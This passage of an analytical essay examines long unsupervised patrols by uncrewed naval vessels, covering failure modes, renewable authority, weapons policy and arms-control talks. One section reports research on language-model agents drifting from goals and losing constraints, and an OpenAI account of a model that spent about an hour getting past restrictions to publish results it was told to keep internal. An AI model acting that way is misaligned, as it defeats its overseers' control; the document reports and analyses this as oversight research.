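Counting decisions can also give too little weight to a single dangerous one. Suppose that each of 1,000 steering decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, while a single decision to fire has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing the wrong person. The expected harm from the shot is ten times that of all the steering decisions combined. So although the argument from navigation is persuasive for a vessel that isn't allowed to fire, it is nearly irrelevant once the vessel has that permission.

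The case against a link between endurance and discretion is strongest for the authority to fire. People decide whether software may attack, and longer endurance doesn't change that decision. A navy can leave a ship alone for a month with its weapons locked, much as the Admiralty left captains alone for months without letting them decide whether to fight. It can also watch a boat continuously and let the boat's software fire at anything that comes too close, as in one version of the harbour patrol.

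The rule might not hold under every kind of pressure. A ship that can't shoot while out of contact is an attractive target, because an enemy can jam it and then board it. The longer the ship sails alone, the more chances an enemy has, and the stronger the demand will be to let it defend itself. This is the best reason to think that endurance could eventually affect engagement autonomy as well.

At present, though, the pressure to automate attacks seems to come mainly from speed and jamming, as in Ukraine, and a boat faces those however long it has been at sea. Waiting for permission to investigate vessels, such as three hours to look at a fishing boat, becomes a bigger problem with every week a patrol ship spends at sea. Its commander can solve this by letting the software choose which vessels to investigate, while a person still decides whether to fire.

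## What goes wrong over days but not over minutes, and what reduces the risk?

The facts on which a vessel group's orders are based may well change during a two-week patrol, though they rarely change during a munition's half-hour flight. Even if every engine runs perfectly, by the end of the patrol the group's cameras may be dirty, one of its boats may be missing, and a foreign navy may have noticed it.

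### Orders that events overtake

On 30 June 1815 the American sloop Peacock met the Nautilus, a small warship of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait. Britain and the United States had exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty on 17 February. The British officer said the war was over. The Peacock's captain suspected a trick and demanded that the British officer lower his flag. When he refused, the Peacock opened fire, killing several of the Nautilus's crew.

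The negotiators had expected news to travel slowly, so the treaty set a different deadline for each part of the world, from 12 days off the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters. Any ship captured after the deadline had to be returned to its owner, but deaths could not be reversed.

Radio makes such a delay much less likely, but an enemy can jam it, and a commander with hundreds of boats at sea could forget to tell four of them. The captain's suspicion was also reasonable, because an enemy could fake news of a ceasefire. An uncrewed boat therefore needs a way to check that the message comes from its own side, such as a digital signature.

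New civilian traffic can cause trouble even when nothing in the war has changed. Suppose a port is closed and a group has orders to inspect every vessel that leaves it. If the port reopens on the fifth day and 20 fishing boats come out, software that follows its orders exactly will start chasing them.

One remedy is to state the assumption behind an order as a condition the boats can check. For example, the order might require them to stop approaching vessels and ask for instructions if more than three vessels leave in an hour. This works for a fishing fleet, but not for a ceasefire, which the boats' cameras can't detect. Orders need a time limit to account for changes of that kind.

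### Dirty cameras, missing boats and small errors

Salt dries on lenses, spray gets into connectors, and growth on the hull slows a boat down. A slow decline can be harder to notice than a breakdown because the boat keeps sending reports. Suppose a camera can identify vessels across a strip six nautical miles wide, each boat patrols a lane five miles wide, and the camera loses 2 percent of its remaining range every day. From about the ninth day, the strip is narrower than the lane. By the fourteenth, it is 4.5 miles wide, so half a mile of each lane goes unwatched while the boat keeps sending accurate reports that its camera has detected nothing.

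Wipers and fresh water help. The boats can also test each other's cameras. If boat B's radio signal places it two miles from boat A, A's camera should be able to find B. When it can't, the software can narrow A's lane or alert the people ashore that part of the area is not covered.

Boats will also break down. If each of four boats has a 2 percent chance of failing on any day, the chance that all four are working after 14 days is 32 percent, and the chance that no more than two are working is 26 percent. Over half an hour, the chance of losing even one is less than 0.2 percent. Software can reassign a missing boat's work, but two boats covering four lanes will take longer to reach a contact and have fewer chances to get a second view of it.

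A replacement may also lack information the missing boat had, such as that a nearby trawler is friendly and an officer has told the group to leave it alone. Restrictions therefore need to pass to the new boat with the task. If the missing boat is only out of contact, two boats could end up trailing the same vessel. Giving each boat its task for a fixed period, such as an hour, reduces this problem. A boat that can't renew its claim drops the task when the period ends, and the other boats have a record of that time.

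The right response to losing a boat also depends on why it was lost. If it hit a mine, software that detects only an empty lane will send another boat into the same minefield. A simple rule would require a person's approval before any boat enters an area where the group has just lost one.

The best-known case of a small software error that grew with time is the failure of a Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery should have tried to intercept it, but its clock was wrong. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one tenth as a binary number of limited length, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every count. After 100 hours the error had reached a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery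 looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

After half an hour, the error would have been about three metres. Restarting the computer would have removed it, and corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

A slow boat can tolerate a much larger clock error than a missile battery, but its estimate of its own position is more vulnerable. Without GPS, a boat that misjudges its speed by a tenth of a knot will be about 90 metres off after half an hour and 34 nautical miles off after 14 days, which could easily put it in another country's waters. The remedies are to compare the estimate regularly with something outside the boat, such as a charted lighthouse, and to restart the computers on a schedule, one boat at a time. Testers also need to run the software for longer than the planned mission, since a half-hour trial wouldn't have revealed the Patriot's fault.

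### Saildrones and a glider

An uncrewed vessel that stays in one area gives other navies time to find and seize it. In 2022, Iran twice in one week seized Saildrone Explorers, small sailing drones that the US Navy was using to watch Middle Eastern waters.

The first case began on the night of 29 August, when an Iranian support ship, the Shahid Baziar, began towing a Saildrone in the Gulf. Binnie (2022) reports that the Navy sent a patrol ship, the Thunderbolt, and a helicopter. The Iranians released the Saildrone after four hours, according to the United States Institute of Peace's reference site, The Iran Primer.

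On 1 September the Iranian warship Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the southern Red Sea. *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022), from NAVCENT, the Navy's regional command, says the boats had operated in the area for more than 200 consecutive days without incident. The Navy detected the Iranian ship's approach at about 2 p.m. Two nearby American destroyers each launched a helicopter, but the Jamaran kept the boats until 8 a.m. the next day. The cameras were missing when the Navy got the boats back. Al-Monitor (2022) reported it was unclear whether the Iranians had taken the cameras or knocked them off while hauling the boats aboard.

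China seized an underwater glider, a slow drone that measures the ocean, on 15 December 2016. The glider had finished a pre-programmed survey and was returning to its support ship, the Bowditch, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). The Bowditch was trying to recover it and a second glider when a Chinese submarine rescue ship sent out a small boat that took the first one (Cronk, in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*). The glider carried a notice in English warning people not to remove it from the water, an official said in Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016). China returned it four days later, after a formal protest.

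How much the vessels decided for themselves had little to do with any of these seizures. The Saildrones were taking photographs in an assigned area and the glider was following a fixed route. A lack of supervision doesn't explain the seizures either, since crewed American ships were close by in all three cases. Those ships probably helped get the vessels back, but they didn't prevent the seizures.

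The time at sea did matter. If we treat the Red Sea case as one seizure in 200 days, the risk is 0.5 percent per day, about 7 percent over a 14-day patrol, and 0.01 percent over half an hour. One incident is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and the risk surely depends on where the boat is, but it is hard to see how anyone could board and search a munition in flight.

A navy can limit its losses by putting little of value on board. Popular Science's *Iran grabbed two of the Navy's Saildrones earlier this month. Why?* reports that the Navy said the first Saildrone's technology was available commercially. A vessel that plans for a group is harder to make disposable because it carries orders, charts of the patrol area and the codes for communicating with the others. Designers can fit a switch that erases the codes when somebody opens the case. They can also give each boat its own codes,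 so the group can stop accepting messages from a captured boat without changing the other boats' codes.

Losing a vessel can still cause harm after it is returned, because eighteen hours, let alone four days, is long enough to copy a disk or install something new. A careful owner would reload all the software and inspect the hardware before letting a returned boat rejoin its group.

### When nobody saw the encounter

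The Congressional Research Service lists, among the issues for Congress, whether large USVs could lead to "miscalculation or escalation at sea". In the Red Sea, a dispute over two small, unarmed boats led within hours to an overnight standoff between two American destroyers and an Iranian warship, though nobody was hurt.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Binnie's *Second incident highlights Iranian threat to US unmanned fleet*, Iran claimed the Saildrones threatened navigation. The US Navy said they were at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane. An American official said the Jamaran's crew had covered the boats with tarpaulins and denied having any American property, according to The War Zone's *Iran Briefly Seized Two U.S. Navy Unmanned Sailboats In The Red Sea*. Iranian television then showed sailors pushing the boats over the side.

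American officers at least knew about the seizure as it happened. If someone checked the boats only every six hours, they would learn of a seizure about three hours late on average. By then, a ship that had taken a boat and left at 15 knots would be about 45 nautical miles away, and its government might already have published its own account. The officer would have to decide how to respond from a few old pictures and whatever else the boat had sent before it stopped transmitting.

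A boat can also provoke a confrontation. Suppose it is trailing a foreign warship at night, the warship turns, and the boat's software steers it across the warship's bow to avoid a collision. The captain sees a small uncrewed craft approaching quickly and has good reason to shoot, because Ukraine has used such boats to attack warships. Keeping well away from warships, stopping when hailed, and waking an operator at the first sight of a warship would all reduce this risk, but they would also make the boat worse at trailing warships. If the other side destroys an uncrewed boat, a person should decide how to respond, because there is no crew to save and so less need to hurry.

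### A 12-hour authority on a 14-day patrol

A navy can limit how long any mistake lasts by making a group's authority expire unless a person renews it. Suppose four boats start a 14-day patrol at 06:00 with a 12-hour authority to approach and follow unknown vessels. An officer has to renew it at 18:00 and 06:00 each day, 27 times in all.

The renewal is a short signed message that gives the area, the permitted tasks and the time of expiry. In the two hours before each renewal, the boats send a status report, and the officer checks it against the latest news. An automatic signal that the link is working must not count as a renewal, because it doesn't show that anyone has checked the report. Each renewal carries a number so that the boats can reject an old message that an enemy has recorded and replayed. To enforce the expiry time, the boats need a clock that an enemy can't turn back with false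 GPS signals. An ordinary quartz clock, which might drift by 24 seconds in two weeks, is accurate enough.

On the ninth day, somebody jams the links.

| Time | What the boats do |
|---|---|
| 16:00 | Send the status report. No renewal arrives, and the patrol continues. |
| 17:00 | Try again over the backup link. The patrol continues. |
| 18:00 | The authority expires. The boats stop approaching and following vessels, but still avoid collisions and record what they see. |
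| 19:15 | Reach a holding area ten miles away, clear of the shipping lane. |
| 06:00 | After 12 hours without authority, start for home, 120 miles and 15 hours away at 8 knots. |

If the link comes back at 21:00, the boats report what they have seen and resume only if the officer issues a new authority. They also reject any renewal that took more than half an hour to arrive, because she based it on older information.

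The boats must always avoid collisions and stay out of foreign waters, even after their authority expires. Otherwise, an expiry at the wrong moment would leave a boat stopped in front of a ferry.

The length of the authority is a compromise between the risk of outdated orders and the risk of a failed renewal. The next table assumes one relevant change every ten days, as in the earlier model of outdated orders, and a single attempt at each renewal, which succeeds 98 percent of the time.

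| Length of authority | Renewals in 14 days | Chance that orders go out of date before expiry | Chance of at least one failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 55 | 2.5% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 27 | 4.9% | 42% |
| 48 hours | 6 | 18% | 11% |
| 14 days | 0 | 75% | 0% |

If every renewal updates the orders, boats under the 12-hour authority spend an average of about 8 hours of the patrol following outdated orders. With a single 14-day authority and no contact, the average is 155 hours.

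A second attempt over an independent link cuts the chance that at least one 12-hour renewal will fail during the patrol from 42 percent to about 1 percent. The checks also take little of the officer's time, since 27 checks of 15 minutes come to less than seven hours.

The main military drawback is that an enemy who knows the rule can jam the links through 18:00, wait for the boats to leave and sail through the gap without firing a shot. If the jamming continues until the boats reach port, they lose 30 hours of patrol to the round trip alone. Changing the renewal times makes this harder to plan, and longer periods of authority force the enemy to jam for longer, but neither removes the weakness.

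A 12-hour authority is also hard to combine with radio silence. The boats can receive a renewal without transmitting, but the officer must then renew it without knowing what they have seen. For a planned silence of 48 hours, she could issue a 48-hour authority that covers less, perhaps only watching and recording. The group would be less useful for those two days, and a commander who needs it to follow someone in silence would have to accept the greater risk.

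### Weapons, reports, watches, logs and recall

Permission to patrol shouldn't include permission to fire. In a strict version, a second officer sends a separate approval that names one target and lasts ten minutes, and an electronic lock between the planning software and the weapon stays closed without it. A fault in the planning software then can't fire the weapon by itself. A ship at 20 knots can still move more than three miles in ten minutes, so the boat must check that it is still tracking the same vessel. The drawback is that an enemy who jams the link also prevents the boat from receiving approval to fire.

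Scheduled reports are useful partly because their absence is a warning. If a boat that reports every hour misses two reports, somebody should start looking for it, even if its last report was normal. Reports are more useful when they include measurements an officer can check, such as the closest distance to another vessel in the past hour or the difference between two estimates of the boat's position, because "all normal" means only that the software has detected no problem.

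One desk staffed around the clock for 14 days needs 42 eight-hour shifts. Rotating the watch keeps people alert and lets somebody new question an old assumption, but it creates 41 handovers. If each officer reads only the previous officer's summary, an early mistake, such as identifying a trawler as friendly, can be passed on at every handover. The incoming officer should therefore compare the group's behaviour with the original orders each time.

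A tamper-resistant log records what the boats detected, what the software chose and who approved it. In a common design, the computer calculates a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those of later entries. A captor who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the boat regularly sends the latest fingerprint ashore. At 32 bytes, it fits in a status report. The log can't show that the camera data was accurate, and a captor can still destroy it. But a copy of the Saildrones' positions that neither side could alter might have helped to settle whether they were near the traffic lane.

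An officer who sees a mistake can recall the group within minutes instead of waiting up to 12 hours for its authority to expire. But recall needs a working link, which Ukraine didn't have when its four boats were heading for Romania. Expiry works without a link, so each method makes up for the other's weakness. A team can test recall on the first day by turning each boat round while it is still close to port.

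### AI agents on long tasks

Researchers have recently studied long unsupervised work in a very different kind of system, the language-model agent. This is a program in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots, uses tools to carry out a task step by step. Over a long task, the agent may start to depart from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models the job of managing a simulated share portfolio. Each model was instructed to pursue one goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other. The researchers compared each model's purchases with those it made without pressure. If a model normally put 80 percent of its budget into shares that suited its goal, but only 60 percent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

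All four models drifted to some degree. With a plainly worded profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Firmly telling the models to ignore everything except their goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue one goal for a while and then return to another. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The models failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones, so much of the drift came from inaction. A group of boats could similarly keep following tankers after being ordered to switch to fishing boats.

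Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, so time itself was probably not the cause. Drift rose again when they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. They think the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

Newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But some of them continued the drift when they took over a run from a weaker model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A watch officer who reads only the previous officer's notes faces a similar problem. The effect varied a lot between models, and between the original simulation and a simulated emergency room.

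*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) links goal drift in coding agents to pressure from the model's surroundings, material that accumulates during the task, and conflict with values the model learned in training.

A model can stop obeying limits on its behaviour while still pursuing its goal. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight rules during a simulated computer fault. Some rules required an action, such as including an incident number in every reply, and others prohibited one, such as using bullet points. One model obeyed the bullet-point rule 73 percent of the time at the fifth turn of the conversation and 33 percent at the sixteenth, but it always included the incident number.

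This result is worrying for anyone who relies on scheduled reports, because an agent could keep filing them perfectly after it had stopped obeying a prohibition. Repeating the rules in time restored obedience, which supports restating the limits at every renewal. However, the rules concerned only formatting, and one of the four models that Gamage tracked rule by rule hardly broke any. Nobody has shown that obedience to a rule against entering foreign waters would decline at the same rate.

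Agents on long tasks also summarise their own records to save space, and the summary can lose a restriction. *Governance Decay* (2026) finds that this mostly affects rules specific to one job, and that keeping such rules separate from the summary is a defence with little overhead. It protects only rules that somebody has written down, and it fails if an outsider can impersonate the operator, so the operator needs a separate trusted channel.

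A rule can also get lost when several agents pass work between them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and asks whether a rule is still fresh, inherited, enforceable and auditable at each stage. The same questions would be sensible when one boat takes over another's task.

Reliability is a separate problem from drift. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. An agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty and does not mean that an agent can safely work alone for that long.

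The tasks an AI model usually completes are much shorter than those it completes half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the best 80 percent horizon in April 2026 as 1.5 hours. METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours. The figures may belong to different models, but they suggest that requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent cuts the task length to about an eighth.

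If the logistic curve METR fits to its results continued with the same slope, the 95 percent horizon would be about nine minutes and the 99 percent horizon less than one minute. These numbers are only illustrative, because METR would need many more tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon and doesn't publish one. They also reflect results from spring 2026, and METR has added stronger models since.

A patrol, however, is a series of short tasks rather than one enormous one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, and deciding which boat should look at which contact usually takes minutes. But a group that makes one such decision every four hours makes 84 in 14 days, and even if each decision is 99 percent reliable, there is a 57 percent chance of at least one mistake.

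*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of tests that METR released in November 2026. Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check but did worse on work that depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress on real work inside OpenAI has also been much slower than the benchmark trends. Deciding whether a fishing boat is behaving oddly is closer to judgement than to work that a computer can check.

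The closest thing to a field report is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had let some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case the model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but the task's materials included instructions to publish them. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such an obstacle.

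OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something nobody would have approved. It paused access, trained the model to retain instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. In replays of earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

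This evidence is useful because it comes from real work instead of a simulated share market. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it didn't publish how often the failures occurred or what fraction the monitor caught.

### Do these findings apply to boats?

Public accounts of Sea Hunter, Seahawk, the GARCs, the Corsairs and Ukraine's boats contain no mention of a fielded group of naval vessels using a language model for planning. This is only weak evidence that none does, because navies reveal little about their software. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes the nearest example, an experiment in which a model that interprets images chooses an emergency path for a single vessel.

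The planning methods researchers have described for boats work differently. The software JPL tested matched boats to places by calculating the lowest total cost from their current positions. It would make the same choice from the same data on the fourteenth day as on the first, because it has no long conversation to copy or summarise. It can still act on bad images from a dirty camera or on an outdated order, but goal drift in a share-trading agent is poor evidence that it would drift from its task.

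The findings would matter much more if a navy had a language model assign tasks, which could be tempting because an officer could then give the group orders in ordinary English. The model would be reading two weeks of its own reports and might be continuing work that another boat had already got wrong. The 12-hour authority would suit such a planner fairly well, provided that the expiry time, the patrol boundary and the weapons lock were in separate software that the model couldn't change. The officer would also need to review the whole patrol so far at each renewal, because a boat that moved one mile closer to a foreign coast every 12 hours would look almost normal at each check.

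## What do law and military policy require of a weapon that acts for days?

Neither treaties nor American military policy limit how long an armed vessel may operate without a person's review, so a navy that makes its boats' authority expire every 12 hours does so by choice. Both do restrict how a vessel may use its weapons, though some of these restrictions become harder to apply as a mission gets longer.

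### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. The later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what they may do once a person has switched them on:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
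- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with controls that let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The directive doesn't apply to mines or unarmed vessels, so it wouldn't cover an unarmed Seahawk even if the vessel crossed an ocean with nobody monitoring it.

Weapons that the directive does cover must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a requirement for a human in the loop, but no such requirement exists. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may describe current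 practice, but the directive doesn't require it. The Pentagon's targeting manual, which was revised in April, envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons go through review. This makes the reviews and waivers hard to check, and the public can't tell whether any uncrewed vessel has needed a review or passed one.

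The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend uncrewed vessels against equipment, such as boats and missiles, but not if they target people. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this exemption is new. A weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only if it is for stopping sudden or overwhelming attacks, and Scharre observes that the exemption for uncrewed vessels has no such condition.

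### A 20-day patrol

The directive requires a weapon to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

A period as long as 20 days still counts as a time limit, however. Suppose a commander sends an armed uncrewed ship to patrol a box of 100 by 60 nautical miles for 20 days. If she intends it to search for and attack enemy missile boats throughout, an attack on the nineteenth day is within her timeframe. But if relevant changes occur on average once every ten days, as in the earlier model, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will make her orders out of date before the patrol ends.

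The rule may cover even less than this, because it applies to "engagements", which the directive doesn't define. If an engagement is a single attack, from the choice of target to the explosion, the rule limits only those few minutes, not the 20 days of searching. Scharre's broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, but a navy could cite the wording to defend the narrow one.

| Orders for the ship | Category | Senior review | How long the orders may last |
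|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and report, with no weapons aboard | Outside the directive | No | No limit |
| Attack only vessels that an officer selects | Semi-autonomous | No | No stated limit on how old a selection may be |
| Defend itself, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised | No | As long as the commander intends |
| Search for enemy missile boats and attack them | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived | As long as the commander intends |

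The directive also used to contain an explicit rule for lost communications. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if the link failed, they would attack only targets an authorised person had already selected.

The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical effect may be small, because a weapon that starts to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so would normally need senior review. But designers now have to work this out from the definitions.

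Neither version settles what the ship may do about targets an operator selected long ago. Suppose an officer selects a flotilla of three missile boats on the first morning, jamming cuts the link on the twelfth day, and the ship finds three missile boats on the fourteenth. The 2023 glossary gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a group that an operator can select, and it sets no expiry date for the selection, so the ship may attack provided these are the same three boats.

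After 13 days, it is difficult to establish that a boat the weapon finds is the one its operators selected. Under the glossary, a type of target does not count as a selected target, so software that recognises only the model of boat would be choosing a new target. A homing missile has a milder version of this problem, since it may start looking for its target after launch. It still counts as semi-autonomous if the people who fire it follow procedures that maximise the chance that its seeker will find only the selected target. Such procedures can work because a ship at 20 knots moves less than two nautical miles during a five-minute flight. In 13 days at 10 knots, the flotilla could have sailed more than 3,000 nautical miles, and other boats of the same model could have entered the box. A long delay can therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon effectively pick its own targets, even if its software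 is unchanged.

The exemption for self-defence has a similar weakness. A weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets an operator intervene, but no operator can do so during a 48-hour radio silence. Because the exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, a planned silence should probably count against exempting it. It is less clear whether a silence caused by enemy jamming should too.

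### An overdue revision

These rules may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Congress may also act, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

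CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. This would matter for groups of vessels because software that divides work among boats might decide which boat meets which ship without ever firing a weapon. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, argues instead for tightening the existing definitions without overhauling them.

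New wording would help only if the people who build weapons follow it. The 2023 version already requires a monitoring regime before the armed forces field a weapon that needs senior review. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey is weak evidence about armed vessels because the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the GAO was checking them against separate guidelines from 2021. Still, a ship on a 20-day patrol needs monitoring more than most weapons do.

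### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. An officer who has no contact with the ship can't do that, so only the software could.

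The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For all others it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

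These limits exist because whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where. If two vessels a day enter the patrol box, a ship authorized for 12 hours will meet about one, and a ship authorized for 20 days will meet about 40. The officer could think carefully about one encounter in advance, but hardly about 40. A smaller box would reduce the number, as would a limit on scale, such as one attack before the ship needs new authorization. The ICRC's 2021 position doesn't specify a number of hours, and no single number would suit both a busy strait and a closed stretch of ocean.

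Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 the treaty's group of government experts agreed that states should limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation "when necessary", which leaves each state to decide when that is. Working drafts in 2025 kept the idea but still set no limit in hours or days. Anews reports that before the review conference of November 2026, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

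The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", but the ICRC considered it a missed opportunity and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

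About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though its naval drone unit wants boats that search for targets by themselves.

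The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, any one of them could block it. Diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom that some formal sessions were also cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

A country can support a treaty without supporting a fixed time limit. Supporters of fixed limits argue that people can foresee a weapon's effects only over a short time and a small area, and that limits commanders set for themselves may not restrain them much. Opponents of new binding rules generally reply that existing law is enough. The United States has also argued at the talks that the right degree of human judgement differs between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

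The American argument is persuasive against setting one maximum duration for every weapon. A one-hour limit would be long for a munition over a city but too short for a patrol ship to get far from port. Other countries also couldn't easily verify a limit that exists only in software. But neither point justifies letting a commander leave the duration vague. A treaty could require her to state a maximum before each mission and keep a record that investigators could examine if something went wrong.

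InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think countries should prepare for talks outside the UN framework. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997. Countries in such talks could agree on stricter limits without Russia's consent, but a treaty wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, possibly including those that build the most armed vessels.

### The one-hour rule for mines

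Governments have agreed on a fixed time limit for a weapon at sea before. Both sides laid mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and many broke loose and drifted. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegation said that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them on fishing and trading boats. The conference produced Hague Convention VIII, which has different rules for different weapons:

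| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | Within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its target |

The convention sets no fixed deadline for making an anchored mine harmless if it stays in place, but the country that laid it must do its utmost to make it harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the minefield, that country must announce the danger area as soon as military needs allow. The convention is therefore strictest about a weapon that could end up anywhere, and allows more time for one whose position is known.

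The comparison with mines is quite close for the four explosive uncrewed boats that Ukraine lost in June 2026. One of them blew up in Constanța at least 16 hours after Ukraine lost contact with it. Under a one-hour rule, all four would have been harmless long before they reached Romanian waters. However, an hour protects less against a boat than against a mine, because a Magura at cruising speed covers 22 nautical miles in that time, while a mine drifting at one knot covers one.

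A patrol ship that stays inside an announced area has more in common with an anchored mine, because other ships know where the danger is and can avoid it. By this analogy, a navy could leave the ship unsupervised for longer, provided the ship stayed in the area and became harmless if it left.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, while an uncrewed ship may be able to distinguish a ferry from a frigate and hold its fire. It can also become harmless without being destroyed, by locking its weapons and returning home. But unlike a mine, it can go looking for a target. The drafters of the 1907 rules also didn't have to decide whether a weapon is under control when its operator can send orders but has chosen not to listen for replies, as during radio silence.

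Some later mines are hard to distinguish from autonomous weapons. From 1979 the US Navy had a moored mine called CAPTOR, which listened for submarines and launched a homing torpedo when it detected one. It could wait for months and choose a target alone, though only in one place and against one kind of target. American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, still excludes mines without defining them, and it isn't obvious whether a boat that anchored, switched off its engine and waited for a warship would count as one.

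### Can it be a warship with nobody aboard?

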